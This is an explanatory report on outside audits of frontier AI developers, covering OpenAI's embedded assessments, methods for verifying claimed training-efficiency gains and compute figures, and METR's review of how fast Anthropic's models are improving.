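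### Is the pace of progress in scope?

None of the four assessments covers efficiency or the pace of progress. OpenAI describes the assessments' initial focus as alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and each assigned task fits that description. An assessor could complete the work without knowing whether OpenAI's methods had improved 2-fold or 20-fold in a year.

Some of this access overlaps with what an efficiency estimate needs. METR can sample models from several points in a large training run, and Apollo can see code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning. But checkpoints from one run show only how a model improves during that run, not how it compares with one trained by an older method. The terms for withholding information would also matter more for an efficiency estimate, because OpenAI could more easily cite intellectual property to withhold data on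 its training methods than to withhold, say, a list of safety incidents.

OpenAI is not alone in omitting efficiency figures. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. It also proposes continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, a schedule that would suit efficiency figures too.

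Adding efficiency might not require a new kind of programme. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. "The compute we need for a fixed loss fell no more than 4-fold this year" would be such a claim, and would be relevant if the company had agreed to limit its pace. The developer would have to make the claim and then let assessors see the training records behind it. METR's separate review of Anthropic examined the pace of progress, so a company can agree to outside scrutiny of its pace.

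### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

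Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, said the company had overpromised in its September pledge and was quietly backing away from it. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack in July. thezvi reports that the other two researchers also see the agreements as a retreat. The dismissals reportedly concerned information shared with outside safety researchers, and thezvi worries that they will make remaining staff more reluctant to speak. He adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

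OpenAI replies that no standard exists for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and can seek formal confirmation of what they hear informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement also links the programme to the White House Accord. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which requires much less than Altman demanded.

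They don't satisfy his pledge, at least in this first phase. An employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues, and doesn't leave after six weeks. The assessors had argued for more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in late September, called for access equivalent to an employee's because tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. METR proposed in October that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

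Still, these agreements let outsiders examine unreleased models and training records that they normally don't see, and no law required OpenAI to sign them. The lack of employee-level access would limit a review of efficiency gains more than it limits Transluce's review of alignment tests. An assessor with that access could look up the compute used in past training runs and ask the people who ran them why a new method worked, whereas an assessor given a fixed list of documents depends on the company to include those records.

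### Money, time and independence

Evaluators depend on the companies they assess even when they charge no fee. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing, provides the workspace and devices, and approves the staff Transluce sends. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies either, but NPR reports that it has acknowledged an incentive to stay on good terms with them because it works with their nonpublic models and uses their products for free. METR also works from a research center that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one METR project had close personal relationships with such staff. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy.

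Commercial ties are a more direct concern. Another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so Accenture has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Neither firm's press release mentioned this. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer while giving the public little independent evidence about them.

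Control over publication can matter as much as money. METR (2026) reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Apollo and Transluce have better terms because both can say publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company decides much of what investigators can examine. That is a high standard, because almost any assessment of confidential systems needs the owner's cooperation unless a law compels access.

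Finding evaluators with no ties to the industry would be difficult. NPR cites an estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organizations exist worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Having evaluators disclose their ties and letting them publish without approval would be a more realistic way to reduce the problem than excluding everyone with a connection.

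Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, says that the companies have all the bargaining power and that laws should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR adds that no such laws exist, but this overlooks Illinois's audit requirement. The limited time given to evaluators supports Kokotajlo's point about bargaining power. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days might be enough to run a set of biology questions, but retraining even a few small models to check an efficiency claim would take an auditor much longer.

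## How could an auditor check a claimed efficiency gain?

To check a claimed efficiency gain, an auditor has to compare two training methods on equal terms. Suppose a developer claims that its new method is 3 times as efficient as its old one because it reaches a certain loss with 10²¹ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²¹. The auditor could check this claim at three levels of thoroughness. In a records check, the auditor reads the code, settings and logs of the developer's runs but trains nothing. In a small replication, the auditor trains models with both methods, using much less compute than the claim covers. A full replication uses as much compute as the original runs.

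### The audit step by step

1. Fix the target and the test text before training anything. The main target here is a loss of 2.50 on text that neither method has trained on. The auditor adds a harder target, a loss of 2.32, to see whether the gain holds in larger runs.
2. Obtain both methods in full, including the code, data and settings. In this case, the new method has new code and a new dataset. If the tokenizers also differ, the auditor compares bits per byte instead of loss per token.
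3. Tune both methods equally, with the same number of trial runs over equally wide ranges of settings. The auditor discovers that the developer tuned only the new method and reused its learning rate for the old one. With a better learning rate, the old method needs only 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.
4. Train both methods at several sizes, and repeat each run from different random starting points. Two runs of the same method end with slightly different losses, so a single pair of runs could mislead.
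5. Fit a curve of loss against compute for each method, and read off the compute that each one needs to reach the targets.
6. Report the ratio together with its uncertainty and the range of compute that the runs covered.

| Comparison | Old method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim, loss of 2.50 | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 3 |
| Both methods tuned, loss of 2.50 | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 2 |
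| Both methods tuned, loss of 2.32 | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 1.5 |

The gain is smaller at the harder target because the old method's curve is steeper. If the gain kept shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, the new method would be worse than the old one at 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same trend, a small replication at 10²⁰ FLOP would show a gain of about 2.7, which could seem to confirm the original claim.

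To calculate the uncertainty, the auditor has to convert differences in loss into differences in compute. Near the main target,

$$\text{gain} \approx 10^{\,\Delta L / s}$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the new method's loss is at equal compute, and $s$ is how much the old method's loss falls when its compute rises tenfold. If $s$ is 0.20 and the new method's loss is 0.06 lower, the gain is 2. Suppose the losses of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.005. With three runs of each method, the difference in average loss is uncertain by about ±0.008 (a 95% interval), so the gain is between 1.8 and 2.2. With one run of each, it is between 1.7 and 2.3. These intervals cover only random variation, and errors from poor tuning can be much larger.

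### Weak baselines

Researchers who propose a new optimizer usually compare it with AdamW, the standard choice for language models, and many have reported that theirs is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that weak baselines explain much of the reported speedup. Several earlier comparisons ran AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 paper. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, enough to account for a claimed twofold speedup.

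To compare the optimizers fairly, the team tuned AdamW and ten alternatives in the same way. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. In one example, this lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. On the invented curve above, that improvement of 0.035 is equivalent to using 1.5 times as much compute, which is the whole difference between the developer's claim of 3 and the auditor's 2.

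The team then fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data for each model size. They used the curve to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match each rival optimizer, and divided that by the data the rival had used. At a fixed model size, this ratio is also the ratio of training compute. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as efficient, and the models trained with them did no better on benchmarks. Extrapolating further, the team predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives in small models, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

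Wen and colleagues also found that comparing unfinished runs can be misleading. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and as they do, the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once. An auditor should therefore compare only completed runs.

Later work disputes how quickly the gains shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only when the researchers used a particular rule to adjust the settings for model size. With the standard rule, the gain shrank rapidly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon kept a 20 to 30% advantage at 1.2 billion parameters, where ordinary Muon had about 10%.

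For their largest models, Wen and colleagues predicted good settings from smaller ones, and they tested the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Poor settings for the new optimizers may therefore explain part of the decline they measured. An auditor who tunes the old method carefully and neglects the new one makes the opposite mistake to the developer's, and may understate the gain.

In a records check, the auditor can count the trial runs used to tune each method. Fifty trials for the new method and one for the old would be a clear warning that the comparison was unfair, but the auditor can't tell from the count how much better the old method could have been. A small replication can measure that for small models. Only a full replication can show whether the best settings for small models still work well at the scale of the claim.

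### AlgoPerf's rules for a fair comparison

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the most developed attempt to set rules for such comparisons. Its design paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), argues that progress had stalled because researchers lacked a convincing way to compare training algorithms. Entrants must train a fixed set of models to fixed scores as fast as possible on identical machines. They can change the training algorithm but not the models, so any difference in speed should come from the algorithm.

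*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which attracted 18 submissions from 10 teams. It had eight tasks, from translation to reconstructing medical scans, and two sets of tuning rules. Under the first, each entrant named in advance one range of settings for all tasks. The organizers drew five combinations from that range and counted the fastest one that succeeded. They repeated the process five times with different random starting points and took the median. Under the second, the algorithm had to tune itself, and any time it spent doing so counted as training time.

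Distributed Shampoo won among the methods with outside tuning. It cut training time by about 28% compared with a well-tuned baseline, a speedup of about 1.4x. Schedule-Free AdamW won among the self-tuning methods and cut training time by about 8%, a speedup of about 1.1x. Both gains are smaller than the twofold gains that papers on new optimizers often claim.

On one image-recognition task, several algorithms reached the required score at least once, but only one did so in most of its five attempts. An auditor who ran each algorithm only once could have recorded a lucky success as a reliable one.

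A second report, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), covers a later round with nine tasks and only self-tuning entries. It found that the second-placed entry, a version of an optimizer called AdEMAMix, never really used its new idea. The entry was supposed to phase in a long-term average of past updates, but its settings spread this over 500,000 steps, and the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000. In effect, it was a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the long-term average came twelfth out of 13. An auditor who measured only speed would have credited the wrong idea, but checking the settings in the records would have revealed the problem.

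The same report found that the ranking depends on the target. If every required score had been 12% easier, Muon would have risen from sixth place to first. A developer that sets the target after seeing the results can therefore choose which method ranks first.

Even equal tuning can favor one method, depending on how much the rules allow. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimizers. Muon was clearly the fastest when each task used its own best settings, but it fell slightly behind NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, when all nine tasks shared one combination. An auditor should report how much tuning was allowed as well as the result.

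AlgoPerf measures time, which depends on software as well as algorithms. Before the first competition, the same task could run up to 60% slower in one of AlgoPerf's two programming frameworks than in the other, and the organizers needed a lot of engineering to bring most of the gaps within 12%. Counting FLOP avoids this problem but doesn't capture hardware utilisation, so it is safest to report both time and FLOP.

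### Which compute counts?

The figures in the invented case cover only the final training runs. If a stronger model wrote some of the text in the new dataset, and both methods had earlier failed runs, the gain depends on whether the auditor includes the compute used to generate that text and the compute used in the failed runs.

| Compute included | Old method (10²¹ FLOP) | New method (10²¹ FLOP) | Gain |
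|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Also writing the synthetic text | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Also failed runs | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Also training the stronger model | 2.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

If the stronger model wrote text for ten models, an auditor could assign each one a tenth of the stronger model's training cost, which would raise the last figure to 0.9.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a rule for which computation to count. The rule includes only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model in its current state.

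- They exclude failed runs and abandoned experiments, because the lessons from these help the field in general.
- They exclude the cost of writing synthetic text, since a developer can reuse the text to train other models.
- For a teacher model, they count the computation it does to guide the student during training, but not the computation that trained the teacher.
- They include reinforcement learning, along with the attempts that the model generates in the process.

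Leaving out the computation used to generate training data can greatly understate the total. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned by playing against itself. During training, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, so an auditor who counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation.

Unlike this proposal, the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that for a distilled model, the guidelines also take into account the compute used to train the original model. A developer could therefore accurately report different gains for the same method under the two sets of rules.

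Both sets of rules are meant for deciding which models a law covers, and they are too loose for checking efficiency claims. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if these total less than 20% of compute. An omission of that size hardly matters for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But if the developer in the invented case left out just under a fifth of the new method's compute at the larger scale, the true gain there would be about 1.2 instead of 1.5.

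Which compute to count also depends on the purpose of the audit. A rival that has no stronger model to write its training text needs to know the total compute. A forecaster who wants to know what the same developer can do next year needs the compute for the next run, since the synthetic text already exists. The auditor can serve both by reporting the compute for the final run first and listing every other item separately.

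An auditor with complete job logs could find all these items by checking the records. Retraining from the developer's finished dataset, at small or full scale, would not reveal any of them, because the auditor would not repeat the failed runs or generate the synthetic text again.

### Is the declared compute correct?

Auditors can estimate the compute of a training run in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. In an invented example, 100 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation for 25,000 seconds, do 10²¹ FLOP. The parameter method uses the $6ND$ rule, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 56 billion training tokens, it also gives about 10²¹ FLOP.

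Real estimates agree less well. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Some differences have innocent causes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that a developer declares as 10²⁵ FLOP may take 1.5 × 10²⁵.

If the auditor used one method for the old run and the other for the new one, a difference of this size could make a true gain of 2 come out as 1.4 or 2.8. Using the same method for both runs removes much of the error. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and regulators to treat a gap of more than 10 times as evidence of a false report. That margin may suit a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is far too wide to test a claimed gain of 3.

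Both estimates rely on the developer's own numbers, so a developer could make them match by carefully falsifying its records. Cloud companies keep separate billing records of how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records are less useful when the developer owns the data center or has close ties to the cloud company.

Runs that a developer doesn't declare at all are harder to find. They matter for efficiency claims because a developer could start its "new" run from a partly trained model and declare only the remaining training. For undeclared runs in general, Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, that regulators keep a map of big computing clusters, and that employees have a safe way to report violations.

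*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another check, which compares a data center's declared uses with its total capacity. Suppose the developer's chips could have done 10 × 10²¹ FLOP during the project, and the declared jobs account for 6 × 10²¹. The remaining 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would be enough to train the new model four times. The chips may have been idle for part of the project, but the auditor would have a reason to ask about the difference.

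### Replaying parts of a training run

An auditor can also test whether a recorded run really happened, using copies of the model that the developer saved at several points in the run. Starting from one copy, the auditor repeats the next few steps and checks whether they lead to the following copy. Repeating the whole run isn't enough because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different parameters.

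The developer must first seal its records with a cryptographic fingerprint, which would reveal any later change. In *OVIG* (2026), the system randomly picks the parts to replay only after the developer has sealed everything, so the developer can't prepare just those parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the auditor must also rule out a forged record that would pass a replay. Limiting the compute a developer could use for forgery helps.

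*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested the approach on a real 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model, with a copy saved every five steps. The researchers planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The audit rejected the run. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

The chance of catching a false record depends on how much the auditor replays. The 100 steps form 20 intervals, three of which contain a planted error. An auditor who replayed six intervals at random would include at least one of those three 68% of the time. If only one interval contained an error, the chance would be 30%.

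Replay seems promising for finding invented or altered logs, but a test on 100 steps of fine-tuning is far smaller than a pretraining run on thousands of chips. Large systems don't always produce the same result twice, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could hide cheating within that tolerance. Replay also can't detect a weak baseline, because if the developer really did train the old method with a bad learning rate, every replayed step will match.

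### Test text in the training data

If the new dataset contains some of the test text, the new method's loss will fall without any gain in efficiency. On the invented curve, a drop of 0.035 from this leakage would multiply the measured gain by 1.5, as much as the untuned baseline did. The test text could come from web pages in the dataset, or from a stronger model that had seen it and reproduced parts of it.

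An auditor can find exact copies of test material by searching the training data for long passages from the test. This search is much less reliable for paraphrases, and it could miss translated or rewritten questions. It is safer for the auditor to write or collect new test text after the developer has sealed its dataset. Suppose the new method's advantage is 0.06 on the fresh text, a twofold efficiency gain, and 0.095 on the developer's test, a threefold gain. Leakage is one likely explanation for the difference, but the developer's test might also resemble the new training data more closely than the fresh text does.

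An auditor can measure the gain at small scale by running a small replication on training data that contains no test material. If the developer's dataset does contain test material, even a full replication on that dataset would reproduce the inflated result, unless the auditor also changed the test.

Repeated tuning creates a milder form of the same problem. If the auditor picks the settings with the lowest loss on the test text, the final result will look slightly too good. The usual remedy is to tune on one set of text and measure on another. AlgoPerf doesn't do this, and Kasimbeg and colleagues list the lack of separate test sets among the limits of the first competition.

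### Claims about the largest models

The invented claim is cheap to check. If a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $3.60 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, 10²¹ FLOP cost about $2,500. Running both methods three times at both targets takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about $210,000, plus the cost of tuning. AlgoPerf's first competition used more chip time. Scoring all the entries took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight chips each, and the organizers concluded that three repetitions instead of five would have been enough.

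At $2.50 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $250 million. If the new method were 1.5 times as efficient as the old one at that scale, matching its result with the old method would cost another $375 million. Erben and colleagues call this kind of evidence prohibitively expensive and raise the possibility of regulators funding some targeted experiments of their own.

The developer is unlikely to have trained a model with the outdated method at the largest scale either, because it has no commercial reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on doing so. If so, its own estimate of the gain at that scale is an extrapolation from smaller runs, and an auditor who repeats those runs will have to extrapolate too.

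The auditor can test the new method's half of the extrapolation with little extra work. Before the next large run, the developer seals a prediction of the final loss, based on its curve for the new method. If the run ends close to the prediction, that curve holds at large scale. This doesn't test the old method's curve at that scale, and the gain depends on both curves. Erben and colleagues mention a related test, in which a developer has to predict its model's evaluation results from earlier ones.

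### Secret code and data

An auditor needs the developer's most valuable secrets to fully compare the new method with the old one. But Erben and colleagues point out that chip counts and running times are usually less sensitive than network designs and datasets. With only the chip counts and running times, the auditor could check how much compute the new run used, though not whether the comparison with the old method was fair.

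If the developer shares its code but not its data, the auditor can train models with both the old and the new code on the same public text. Suppose the new code is 1.6 times as efficient in this test, and the measured gain was 2 when each method used its own data. Better data would then account for the remaining factor of 1.25, provided the two gains multiply. Without the developer's data, however, the auditor could confirm only the gain of 1.6.

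An auditor with access to both can run the comparison on the developer's machines, using test text the developer hasn't seen, and publish only the gain and its uncertainty. This protects the developer's secrets, but readers have to trust the auditor.

Old code may no longer run on new software, and a rebuilt version can differ from the original in ways that nobody notices. The AlgoPerf organizers found, for example, that their two programming frameworks gave the same kind of network different starting parameters by default. The auditor can check a rebuilt method by repeating one of the developer's original small runs and comparing the loss with the loss recorded in the old log.

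### Why a developer might misreport

Developers have reasons to overstate their efficiency gains to investors and to understate them to regulators. They can do either with real results, because the measured gain depends on several choices in the comparison.

| Choice | To make the gain look larger | To make the gain look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Neglect the old method | Neglect the new method |
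| Scale | Report the size with the largest gain | Report the size with the smallest gain |
| Compute | Leave out the new method's synthetic data and failed runs | Count them for the new method only |
| Test text | Use text similar to the new training data | Use text unlike it |

A small replication is the best way to expose poor tuning, whether it inflates or understates the gain. An auditor can find selective reporting of sizes more easily in the records, by asking for every comparison the developer ran and checking which ones it left out. A full replication would add little in these cases, unless the dispute concerns the largest runs.

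A developer can under-report training compute both to avoid regulation and to exaggerate an efficiency gain. Erben and colleagues worry that developers will under-report it to avoid the EU's rules for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reports 0.9 × 10²⁵, the reported figure falls below the threshold, and the developer's method looks about 1.7 times as efficient as it really is.

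Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would catch some false reports, but it would also flag every developer with a real efficiency gain. To tell the two apart, the auditor could check the cloud company's billing records or replay parts of the training run. A full replication using only the reported compute would also work, because the model would fall short of the claimed performance if the developer had underreported.

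An understated gain is harder to catch. A developer could show the auditor a weaker version of its new method and keep the best one for internal use, and tests of the weaker version would still be accurate. The auditor would need to find out which method the developer used to train its latest models, by matching the code to the training logs or talking to the people who trained them. The auditor could also compare what the developer tells regulators with what it tells investors. If it reports a 1.5-fold gain to regulators and a 3-fold gain to investors, it should have to explain which baseline, scale and compute count it used for each figure.

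## What did METR's review establish about the pace of progress at Anthropic?

METR's review of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an outside audit of a leading developer's pace. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal records and interviewed its researchers. On 5 November they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They measured the pace in points on a capability index, not in FLOP saved. Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress from the published version, so readers have to infer how much more efficient the methods became.

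### Anthropic's capability index

The index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model), describes AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and Anthropic combines their results with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so a model's AECI score isn't directly comparable with its score on the public index.

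To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one bend to its models' scores over time. In its simplest form, such a line is

$$A(t) = a + b_1 \min(t - t_0,\, 0) + b_2 \max(t - t_0,\, 0)$$

where $A(t)$ is the score at time $t$, $t_0$ is the date of the bend, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the slopes before and after it. The slope ratio is $b_2/b_1$. If scores rose by 15 points a year before the bend and 30 points a year after it, the ratio is 2.

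The ratio depends on the date of the bend and on whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. An analyst who picks the date after looking at the data can often find one that gives a high ratio. The index's units don't affect the ratio, because multiplying every score by ten would multiply both slopes by ten.

A single strong model can look like an acceleration too. In Anthropic's own analysis from spring 2026, the line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Benjamin Todd wrote at the time, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic might be driving the start of an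 acceleration but it was too early to tell.

The later system cards strengthened the case. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's own figure is 1.9, higher because it also covers unreleased models.

### A threshold at twice the speed

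Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic has publicly compared its own speedup with a factor of 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it.

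METR had already criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It considered the report's staff survey weak evidence and objected that the argument missed the acceleration that could come before full automation. This gap is important because a model can double the output of human researchers without replacing any of them. METR (2026) published the review in May, together with an updated version that anticipated changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public report.

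By August, Anthropic had less evidence to rule out an acceleration. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, notes that Anthropic still called the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. A model that fails a test of research skills probably can't automate research, but one that passes nearly everything could be slightly or far above the test's level. Anthropic therefore has to rely on softer evidence, such as staff reports and the slope of the index.

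METR objected to this report's wording about a factor of 2 and thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What METR could examine

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the review for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it received. The data included much of what an outsider would need to estimate an efficiency gain.

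| Data that METR saw | What such data can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Past algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, data efficiency, inference efficiency and compute utilisation | How much the methods improved |
| Training compute in many areas | Whether faster growth in compute explains the speed-up |
| Benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks and what agents spent on them | How fast the models improved |
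| Headcount, and which staff contributed to which advances | Whether more researchers, or better ones, explain the speed-up |
| Staff surveys, code output, spending on AI agents, documents on autonomous research | How much AI contributed |

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic agreed in advance that the interviews would cover a wide range of topics but exclude particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, and METR believes nobody at the company knows more about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help must have saved much time, but it also meant that METR relied on the company under review to learn how to interpret much of the data.

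Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, but that Anthropic dropped this part of the review midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

In an auditor's terms, METR carried out a records check with interviews, not a replication.

### A slope 1.9 times as steep

According to METR, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

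The interval allows for random variation in the scores under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed the method. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. After reviewing all the evidence, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval at both ends. Most of the staff who worked on the review share METR's judgement, but METR acknowledges that some disagreed.

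dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of an AI model. After October 2025, METR's trend line rises by 29 points a year. dprkay found that a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the data quite well. As a rough check, if the earlier slope was about 15 points a year, the steeper slope would produce about 25 points over a year, and a jump of about 4 points would supply the rest. The two descriptions fit the same past year but lead to different forecasts, because a jump that came from moving to a new class of model won't necessarily happen again.

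dprkay agrees that METR's chart rules out a jump with no change of slope. The unreleased models are central to that argument, but they may add less evidence than they appear to. METR calls three of them Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, which dprkay takes to mean that each pair comes from one pretrained model. Their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. If dprkay is right, these points on the chart partly repeat one another.

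A more important test is industry-wide, and when METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In either case, the choice of comparison shifts the ratio by about as much as the statistical uncertainty does.

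### Staff who feel 12 times as productive

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this is double what staff reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. The estimates have risen quickly all year, from earlier survey values that Todd gives as 2 and then 4.

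METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, Infobae reports, staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

The second reason is a matter of arithmetic. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Suppose half of a research project's time goes to tasks that AI can speed up, such as writing code, and the other half to waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next. A 6-fold speed-up on the first half makes the whole project 1.71 times as fast, and a 12-fold speed-up makes it 1.85 times as fast. If the speed-up rose from 6-fold to 12-fold, staff could truthfully report that their productivity on those tasks had doubled, while the company's pace had increased by only 8%.

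Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised a similar doubt about the earlier figure of 4. It says the figure should mean that the company would be indifferent between having AI help and having no AI but employees who fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

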